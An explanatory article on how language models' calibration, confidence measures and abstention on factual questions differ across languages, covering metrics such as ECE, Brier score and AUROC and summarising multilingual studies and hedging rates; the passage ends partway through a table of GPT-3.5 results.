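# Cross-lingual differences in calibration and abstention on factual questions

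## What are calibration and abstention, and how are they measured?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, following statistical patterns in its training text. People ask these models factual questions in English and dozens of other languages. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Both matter because a hallucination, a false answer presented as fact, is as fluent as a true answer, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs some other sign of whether to trust it.

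*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions meant to test what models can recall without a search engine. One is about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Whether a user asks it in English or Swahili, the model can give the correct date (24 June 1896), give a wrong one, or say that it does not know. It might give the right date in English but a wrong one in Swahili, in an equally assured tone.

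Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in both English and Swahili. In English it declines 30 of the remaining 40 and gets 10 wrong, while in Swahili it never declines and gets all 40 wrong. Swahili speakers then receive four times as many false answers, even though accuracy is equal. A model can also abstain equally well in two languages when its accuracy differs. If it answers 60 questions correctly in English and only 20 in Swahili, but declines three-quarters of the rest in each language, it is less accurate in Swahili but just as likely to decline a question it can't answer.

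The non-hallucination rate measures this. It is the share of abstentions among the questions a model does not answer correctly, or $A/(W+A)$ for $W$ wrong answers and $A$ abstentions. In the example with equal accuracy, the rate is 75% in English and 0% in Swahili; in the example with unequal accuracy, it is 75% in both. The denominator changes with the language. The 80 questions the model fails in Swahili probably include easier ones than the 40 it fails in English, so the two rates describe behaviour on different questions. The rate is also 100% for a model that abstains on every question.

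More accurate models can be worse at admitting when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 expert-level questions and instructed them to answer only when confident. It measured the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. This equals one minus the non-hallucination rate, apart from a small class of partly correct answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5, among the leading models of the time, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%.

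*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" more broadly to mean any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or the reply would be harmful. Only the lack of knowledge is relevant for factual questions. If a study counts every refusal as an admission of ignorance, it will misclassify caution about a sensitive topic as self-knowledge. The paper also describes partial abstention, in which a model responds that it doesn't know and then offers a guess.

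### Four sources of confidence

Confidence is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer is correct. Models have no single built-in measure of confidence, so researchers have to construct one, commonly from token probabilities, the model's judgement of its own answer, agreement among repeated answers, or a figure the model states.

Token probabilities are the most direct. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question the reply is a single letter, so Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, read the probability of each option letter ($t_A$ for the letter A, and so on), rescale the four so that they sum to one, and take the largest as the confidence:

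$$c = \frac{\max(t_A, t_B, t_C, t_D)}{t_A + t_B + t_C + t_D}$$

A free-text answer has no single decisive token, so Terranova and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This average is a much weaker signal because it largely reflects how natural the wording is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows easily from the last. Paraphrase is also a problem, because the model divides its probability between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

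P(True) avoids the wording problem by asking the model a two-way question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability on "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer questions it also helped to show the model several of its other attempts before asking whether the proposed answer was true. The models had up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small by present standards.

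To measure agreement, researchers put the same question to a model many times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, then count how often the same answer returns. If $M$ samples yield answers $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$, the confidence in an answer $\tilde{Y}$ is

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Seven matches in ten samples give 0.7. The method needs no access to the model's internals but it is expensive, and on free text everything hangs on what counts as a match. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, sampled each question 100 times and matched answers as strings of characters. Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups answers by meaning instead.

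Verbalised confidence is the easiest of the four to obtain, because the prompt simply asks for a percentage along with the answer. Xiong and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4 generation mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and well above their actual accuracy. Terranova and colleagues, working with newer models, still saw a preference for multiples of five, but also some figures that were too low to make sense, such as confidence under 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think", but converting these to numbers requires a judgement about what they mean to a reader.

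Calibration results depend on which of these sources of confidence is used. Terranova and colleagues compared them in seven languages on 23 open-weight model variants with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges and verbalised percentages. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement scores but improved that of verbalised percentages. To interpret a finding that a model is "overconfident in Hindi", readers therefore need to know which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

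### Scoring confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words, of all the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Confidence that is on average higher than accuracy is overconfidence; confidence that is lower is underconfidence.

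No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

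The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence, $c^{+}$, than a randomly chosen wrong answer, $c^{-}$, with ties counting half:

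$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in English and 100 in Swahili, all at 80% confidence, and 76 of the English answers and 45 of the Swahili answers are correct. Every answer falls in the same bin, so the ECE is the absolute difference between 0.80 and the accuracy. That difference is 0.04 in English and 0.35 in Swahili. The English Brier score is $0.76 \times 0.2^2 + 0.24 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.18$, and the same calculation for Swahili gives 0.37. The table adds two more invented models.

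| Invented case | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: always 80% confident, 76 of 100 correct | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Swahili: always 80% confident, 45 of 100 correct | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Always 30% confident, 30 of 100 correct | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% confident on 30 correct answers, 85% on 70 wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1 |

The model that always gives 30% and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe, because it is the same for every answer. The last model is badly overconfident, but discarding its answers below 90% removes all the wrong ones and keeps all the correct ones. It still has the worst Brier score in the table, because the score combines calibration and discrimination, and here the calibration error outweighs the good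 discrimination.

Something similar to the 30% case occurs in real multilingual data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on professionally translated exam questions with four options. The model's ECE was 8.2% in Yoruba, better than its 13.9% in French, and its Brier score was also better in Yoruba. But its accuracy in Yoruba was 27.4%, barely above guessing, compared with 51.3% in French, and its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.71. The model's low confidence in Yoruba roughly matched its low accuracy, but its confidence scores did little to help a Yoruba speaker tell which answers were right.

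Pooling languages can also mislead, so ECE and AUROC need to be calculated separately for each language. If a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Swahili, the errors cancel over equal numbers of questions. The pooled ECE is then zero, although it is 0.10 in each language. Pooling can also inflate AUROC. In the earlier example, with 76 correct answers in English and 45 in Swahili, giving every English answer 76% confidence and every Swahili answer 45% raises the pooled AUROC to about 0.66, while it stays at 0.5 within each language. These confidence levels distinguish the easier language from the harder one, but not right answers from wrong ones within either language.

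ECE values from different studies are not strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, and the same answers can give different ECE values under the two schemes. It is therefore safer to compare languages within one study than to compare figures across studies.

### From confidence to a decision

In the simplest form of selective prediction, described in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), a system gives its answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) uses the area under the curve of risk against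 coverage, plotted across all thresholds, as an overall score, where lower is better.

With a threshold of 70%, the invented model above answers all 200 questions, and its risk is 24% in English and 55% in Swahili. A single threshold protects equally against wrong answers in all languages only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in each. If the developer can set a threshold for each language, calibration matters much less than discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. But choosing a sensible threshold for Swahili normally requires a set of Swahili questions with known answers.

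Many models now decide for themselves when to decline, and researchers then grade the replies. The usual scheme comes from SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 English questions that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and another language model assigns one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
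- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- *Not attempted*: the reply does not give the full answer but does not contradict it either, as with "I don't know".

The grading therefore ignores hedges, so a wrong name counts as incorrect even with "I think" in front of it. Haas and colleagues kept the three grades and clarified how to treat replies with several candidates. If the reply eventually commits to one, the grader judges that one; otherwise the question counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. This suggests the grader is reliable in English, but it may still miss an admission of ignorance in Swahili.

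There is less agreement on how to combine the grades into one score. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones, and they point out that it rewards guessing. With $C$ correct answers and $T$ attempts on $N$ questions, the F-score equals $2C/(N+T)$, so one more attempt is expected to raise it whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% can expect to raise its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 15%.

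The alternative they suggest gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability $q$ of being right then scores better on average than abstaining only if $q > p/(1+p)$, which is 50% for $p = 1$ and 90% for $p = 9$. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o got 38.2% correct and 60.8% wrong and almost never declined, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% correct and 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, but with $p = 1$ Claude ranks higher, with $-7.2$ points per hundred questions to GPT-4o's $-22.6$.

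"Hallucination rate" has no fixed denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA. Dividing the same wrong answers by the number of attempted questions gives 56%, and dividing them by the number of questions the model did not get right, as Jackson and colleagues do, gives 51%.

### Why languages might differ

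A language's resource level is the amount of text in it that is available for training. English, French and Chinese are high-resource languages, while Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource. Developers seldom publish the make-up of their training data, so researchers estimate resource levels. Zhou and colleagues use each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They found that most of the models they tested were less well calibrated in other languages than in English. A model trained mostly on English text could do worse in other languages for several reasons.

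A model may have learned fewer facts in Swahili than in English. A fact that thousands of English pages repeat may appear rarely or never in Swahili, and the model may fail to transfer it from English. This lowers accuracy but does not by itself worsen calibration, because the model could lower its confidence to match.

The model may also be worse at detecting when it doesn't know an answer in languages other than English. Any internal signal that separates stored answers from made-up ones has been shaped mostly by training on English, and such signals may not transfer well even within English. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When the model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.61 on a story-completion task. Changing the language is a different kind of shift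 from changing the task, so this result is only suggestive.

The signal may instead be intact, but the model may fail to express it. Models learn to write "I'm not sure" or "70%" largely during instruction tuning and later stages, and Zhou and colleagues note that for LLaMA 3 these stages were primarily in English. A model might then have a good uncertainty signal in Swahili and still answer without expressing any doubt.

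Knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Terranova and colleagues found that language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. Separating the other two explanations requires more than one measure of confidence. In the invented Swahili case, the drop from 76 correct answers to 45 is a difference in knowledge, but the constant 80% confidence could come from either of the other two causes. If the token probabilities or P(True) are just as constant, the model has no usable signal of which Swahili answers are wrong. If they rank the 45 correct answers above the 55 wrong ones, the problem is in how the model reports its confidence.

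## Are models worse calibrated outside English?

Researchers first measured the gap in encoders, models that classify text but do not write answers. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) trained two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an ECE of 7.3% in English and 13.3% on average in the other languages. Swahili was worst, at 19.1%. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only mBERT on XCOPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, showed practically no gap, with an ECE of about 23.5% both in English and in the other languages.

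XLM-R's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in languages with less pre-training text. The correlation between ECE and the logarithm of the amount of text was −0.80 on XNLI and −0.85 on XCOPA, but only −0.41 and −0.48 on the two tasks that mostly cover high-resource languages. ECE was also higher in languages whose syntax differs more from English. Each task covers at most 15 languages, too few to tell whether the amount of text or the difference in syntax matters more.

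Yang, Dan and colleagues found a similar gap in question answering in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They trained five models, the largest being LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, on English questions. They then tested them on XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. Averaged over the five models, ECE was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in the other languages, ranging from about 14% in Spanish and Chinese to 21% in Hindi and Arabic. The share of wrong answers also rose, from about a third in English to 56% in the other languages.

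Neither study tested whether a model remembers facts. A wrong answer on XQuAD in Hindi may mean that the model misread the Hindi passage. Both studies also trained the models for the task only in English, so part of the gap comes from testing them in languages absent from that training. Chatbots answer from a prompt, without separate training for each task, so they need their own tests.

### Eight model families

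Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest such test, on eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU, a four-option exam in 15 languages, and 400 per language from Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The table shows their MMMLU results. The last column averages AUROC over only the non-English languages where the model's accuracy was above 30%; there are no figures by language for Qwen3 and Olmo3.

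| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages | AUROC, others above 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.0% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
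| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 | – |

Seven of the eight families had a lower ECE in English. Olmo3 was the exception, mainly because it was so badly calibrated in English. Zhou and colleagues recomputed the results on random resamples of the questions to see which gaps could be due to chance. For ECE, the 95% intervals for English and the other languages did not overlap in five families (all but Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo3). For AUROC, which measures how well models rank right answers above wrong ones, they did not overlap in seven (all but Olmo3). So the evidence that models do worse outside English is stronger for AUROC than for ECE.

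Results from the Qwen family suggest that broader training narrows the gap. The ECE gap fell from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5, which was trained on text in 29 languages, to 1.6 points in Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not be the reason.

The ECE values in the table need some caution, because several of the figures behind them are impossible under the usual definition. ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score:

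$$\text{ECE} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|c_i - y_i| \le \sqrt{\text{Brier}}$$

The first step holds because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. The second holds because an average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 11.7%, so its ECE could be at most 34.2%, but the published value is 49.7%. Ten of the language results for Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi exceed the limit set by their Brier scores.

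A likely explanation is that the calculation gave all ten bins equal weight, however few answers they held. Mistral got only 0.1% of the Bengali questions right. When almost every answer is wrong, the gap in each bin is roughly its average confidence, and the unweighted average of those gaps over ten bins from 0 to 1 is about 50%. Equal weighting would exaggerate the error wherever most bins hold only a few answers.

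Blind guessing scores 25% on these questions, so a model that scores 0.1% is probably not choosing among the four letters. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include such languages. Excluding languages with accuracy at or below 30% lowers Mistral's ECE outside English to 24.9%, only one point above its English value, and shrinks the AUROC gap from 0.10 to 0.02. But some AUROC gap remains in all six model families with per-language figures, and for LLaMA3 it is still 0.15.

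LLaMA3's fivefold ECE gap also looks smaller when the same kind of question is scored in other ways. Zhou and colleagues tested two alternatives on 200 questions in each of 14 languages. When they computed the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in the other languages. When they let the model write its answer and took the probability of the letter it wrote, ECE was 6.7% and 12.2%. English was better calibrated both times, but by 5 to 7 points instead of 18.

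The gap also appears on open questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. Zhou and colleagues gave LLaMA3 500 general-knowledge questions per language from MKQA, in English and six other languages. It answered 52% correctly in English and 33% in the other languages. ECE was higher outside English with all three measures of confidence: 33.9% against 13.5% with token probabilities, 31.7% against 19.2% with P(True), and 41.1% against 26.9% with verbalised confidence.

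### Does the gap grow as resources shrink?

On Belebele, LLaMA3 had better Brier scores and AUROC in languages with more pages in Common Crawl, the web archive that Zhou and colleagues used to estimate resource level. The rank correlation with resource level was −0.59 for the Brier score and 0.66 for AUROC. The AUROC result is more informative because the Brier score partly reflects accuracy, which also tends to be higher in high-resource languages.

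ECE was not consistently higher in low-resource languages. On Belebele, LLaMA3's ECE was 13.4% in German, where it answered 87% of questions correctly, and 2.4% in West Central Oromo, where it answered 32% correctly. Its AUROC, however, was better in German (0.72) than in Oromo (0.53). On MMMLU, ECE was almost the same for the low-resource group (23.0%) as for the high-resource group (21.7%). It differed more by script, at 16.3% for languages in the Latin alphabet and 27.4% for the rest.

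In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) also found no steady rise in ECE from high- to low-resource languages. They divided nine languages into three resource levels and rescaled the confidence scores on held-out questions before measuring ECE. On Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of about 9% in the high-resource group, 14% in the middle group and 12% in the low-resource group (Urdu and Yoruba). Its accuracy fell steadily, from 81% to 69% to 45%. Qwen3-4B was also worst calibrated in the middle group.

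LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU was lower in Yoruba than in any other language except English, even though its accuracy in Yoruba was close to chance. Its average confidence was 31.5% on the Yoruba questions it got right and 28.7% on those it got wrong.

### Overconfident or underconfident?

Models can be overconfident or underconfident outside English, although they are often said to be overconfident in low-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues found that Aya, a model trained for many languages, was overconfident on MMMLU, averaging 77% confidence and 49% accuracy. It was overconfident in English too. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, averaging 34.5% confidence and 41.2% accuracy. The table gives some of LLaMA3's results by language.

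| LLaMA3 on MMMLU | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 23.8 points |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | 12.1 points |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 5.0 points |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | 4.0 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 3.9 points |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 2.8 points |

LLaMA3 was most underconfident in Japanese, a high-resource language. In Swahili and Yoruba, its average confidence was within two points of its accuracy, but its confidence did not differ much between right and wrong answers.

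Some of the underconfidence may come from how confidence was measured. Average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, but if the probabilities of four options sum to one, the largest is at least 25%. The probabilities of the four answer letters must therefore have summed to less than one on at least some questions, with the rest going to other tokens. The low confidence may partly reflect uncertainty about how to format the answer, as well as about which answer was right. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one would raise the measured confidence, perhaps by enough to remove the underconfidence in some languages.

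LLaMA3 was underconfident in Japanese on one test, but on the open questions in MKQA it was overconfident. It answered 18.4% of them correctly, and its ECE from token probabilities was 45.3%. With standard bin weights, underconfidence can contribute at most 18.4 points to that error, because confidence can't fall below zero. At least 26.9 points must therefore come from overconfidence.

Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident even in languages the tuning data doesn't contain. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on instruction data in high-resource languages and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. They rescaled the option probabilities to sum to one. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.3% on the 42-language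 test. Tuning on Alpaca, one of their three instruction sets, raised this to 16.2%, while accuracy went from 43.1% to 44.0%. Tuning on Tulu 3 instead raised ECE to 7.3%. The worst result was for Gemma 2 2B, whose ECE rose from 5.1% to 31.7% after tuning on the third set, OpenHermes.

In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not. But Huang and colleagues found increasing overconfidence in every language they examined, so the problem also affects languages with more training text. A language with little training text can still have a low ECE. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 2.7% in Bengali and 5.5% in Amharic, although its accuracy in Amharic was only 29%.

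The model Zhou and colleagues call LLaMA3 is Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the two studies started from the same base model and reached opposite conclusions about direction. Their models were tuned differently, and they calculated confidence differently. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The general claim that models are overconfident in low-resource languages can therefore be checked only for a specified model, kind of question and measure of confidence.

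### Is it only lower accuracy?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a model is equally confident in every language but less accurate outside English, like the hypothetical model that is always 80% confident.

Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, comes close to this pattern. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), its average confidence on medical questions was about 61% in both languages. Its accuracy was 37% in English and lower in Arabic, where it was only about seven points above chance. The Arabic and English questions came from different exams, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to harder questions, but its confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Aya also partly fits, since Zhou and colleagues found that its confidence was distributed similarly in English and in the other languages.

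Other models do lower their confidence. LLaMA3's average confidence on MMMLU fell by 24 points outside English, more than the 20-point fall in its accuracy. Yang and colleagues' models probably fall somewhere in between. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Outside English, their models had 44% accuracy and an ECE of 18%, so their average confidence was at most 62%. If they were overconfident in English, where accuracy was 67.5%, their confidence must have dropped by at least 5 points, while accuracy fell by 23.

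To test this explanation, Terranova and colleagues gave 23 model variants the same 1,000 exam questions in each of seven languages. They measured confidence in five ways: token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, verbalised percentages, and hedges with and without worked examples in the prompt. They compared each pair of languages across the models and methods, correcting for the number of comparisons. ECE was significantly lower in English than in German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, but the difference between English and French was not significant.

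The results for discrimination were different. AUROC was significantly higher for English than for French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not significantly higher than for German or Hindi. French had an ECE statistically indistinguishable from that of English, but its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

To control for accuracy, Terranova and colleagues fitted two regressions:

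$$\text{ECE} \sim \text{language} + \text{model} + \text{method}$$

$$\text{ECE} \sim \text{accuracy} + \text{language} + \text{model} + \text{method}$$

Adding accuracy to the regression explained a further 13% of the variance in ECE, and higher accuracy went with lower ECE. But language remained a significant predictor ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$). Lower accuracy accounts for part of the gap in these data but, if the regression is adequate, not all of it.

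The regression may not be fully adequate. It assumes that ECE changes linearly with accuracy, but a model that always gives confidence $c$ and has accuracy $a$ has an ECE of $|c-a|$, which falls as accuracy approaches $c$ and rises beyond it. A straight line can't fit that shape, and the regression may attribute some of the misfit to language. It also uses average accuracy, so it can't show whether the model fails on the same questions in Hindi as in English.

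Even a perfect control for accuracy would not show whether the remaining effect of language comes from the model's internal confidence, the way it expresses that confidence, or the translation of the questions. Accuracy explained most of the difference between languages when models stated their confidence as a percentage, but language itself had a strong effect when they used hedges without being given examples. The hedge scores depend on how native speakers rated similar phrases, so part of that effect may come from differences between the raters. All seven languages have plenty of training text by world standards, so the results may not hold for languages with less, such as Swahili or Yoruba.

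The uncontrolled gap is the one that matters to users. A Hindi speaker who relies on a stated confidence of 80% is equally misled whether the shortfall comes from missing knowledge or poorly estimated confidence. The control is useful for choosing a remedy.

AUROC may seem to avoid the problem, because lowering all of a model's confidence scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, however, it also tends to fall with accuracy, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, is fully confident in those, and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, always with the same low confidence. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. A known answer always ranks above a wrong one, and a lucky guess ties with it, so

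$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}(1-k)}{a}$$

LLaMA3's accuracy on MMMLU was 61.2% in English and averaged 41.5% in the other languages. At those accuracies, the imaginary model's AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.76, a drop of 0.13, even though it separates known answers from guesses perfectly in every language. LLaMA3's AUROC fell by 0.16. Lucky guesses could in principle explain most of that drop, though LLaMA3 ranks its answers less well than the imaginary model even in English.

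Terranova and colleagues' data give less support to this explanation. In their regression, accuracy was not significantly associated with AUROC ($p = 0.35$) after controlling for language, model and method. Open-ended questions would be a better test, since blind guesses are rarely right on them.

### Larger and proprietary models

Increasing model size alone does not seem to close the gap. Zhou and colleagues also tested a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMMLU. Over the 15 languages, its ECE averaged 23.5% and its AUROC 0.65, close to the 8-billion-parameter version's 22.4% and 0.64. In both models, confidence taken from a layer shortly before the last was better calibrated for most non-English languages, which suggests that the final layers contribute to the problem.

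Terranova and colleagues found that overall ECE improved with model size between 1 and 32 billion parameters, but this does not show that other languages catch up with English. The trend could reverse among the older encoders. In Yang and colleagues' results, XLM-R's ECE on XQuAD was 12.4% for the base version and 21.6% for the large one, although they write that calibration improves with size.

For proprietary models, researchers usually have to judge confidence from what the model writes. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the languages tested. Across all languages, it was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 70B and 49% for Llama 8B. This rate matters to readers who trust confident answers, but it rises whenever accuracy falls,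 even if the model's wording stays the same. The higher rate in Mandarin therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at judging its own answers in that language.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) compared the confidence that 12 models stated as percentages in nine languages, and also found the best calibration in English. Models that reasoned at length before answering were better calibrated than the others. These results and those for GPT-4o date from 2025, several model generations ago.

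One recent result suggests that the gap is avoidable, at least on easier tasks. *Zuse* (2026) describes a family of models for European languages that choose among given options and return a probability for each. It tests them on parallel reading and topic-classification questions in 26 languages, with 400 questions per language. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the difference between average confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, compared with about 1.4 from sampling noise alone. The two smaller models were just as consistent across languages. However, the questions did not require recalling facts, and a consistent average difference does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in every language.

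## Do models hedge alike in every language, and do readers hear the hedges alike?

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, so they judge how sure a model is from its wording, including its hedges. A model that hedges often does not necessarily hedge its wrong answers more than its right ones, and neither the frequency of hedges nor their link to errors determines how readers interpret them.

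A short calculation separates frequency from usefulness. Let $h_W$ be the share of its wrong answers that a model hedges, and $h_R$ the share of its right answers that it hedges. If a hedge counts as low confidence and its absence as high confidence, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_W - h_R)$$

The score depends only on the difference between how often a model hedges its wrong answers and how often it hedges its right ones. A model that hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones scores 0.55, and so does a model that hedges 15% and 5%. Counting hedges in Japanese and English therefore doesn't show in which language they are more useful.

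Even in English, hedges only weakly separate wrong answers from right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The prompts did not ask the models to state their confidence. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57 when answers are classed only as hedged or unhedged. The paper reports 0.56 on a three-level scale that also separates emphatic answers from plain ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The prompt told the models to be concise, so they may hedge more in ordinary use.

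### Hedging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

An early multilingual test found almost no hedging in any language. In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 trivia questions in six languages. They machine-translated the questions from English, and one native speaker per language then corrected the translations and labelled each answer for correctness and confidence of wording.

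| GPT-3.5 on trivia | Correct | Confident wording | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| German | 77.7% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Dutch | 73.6% | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 70.0% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Hindi | 13.0% | 100% | 0% |
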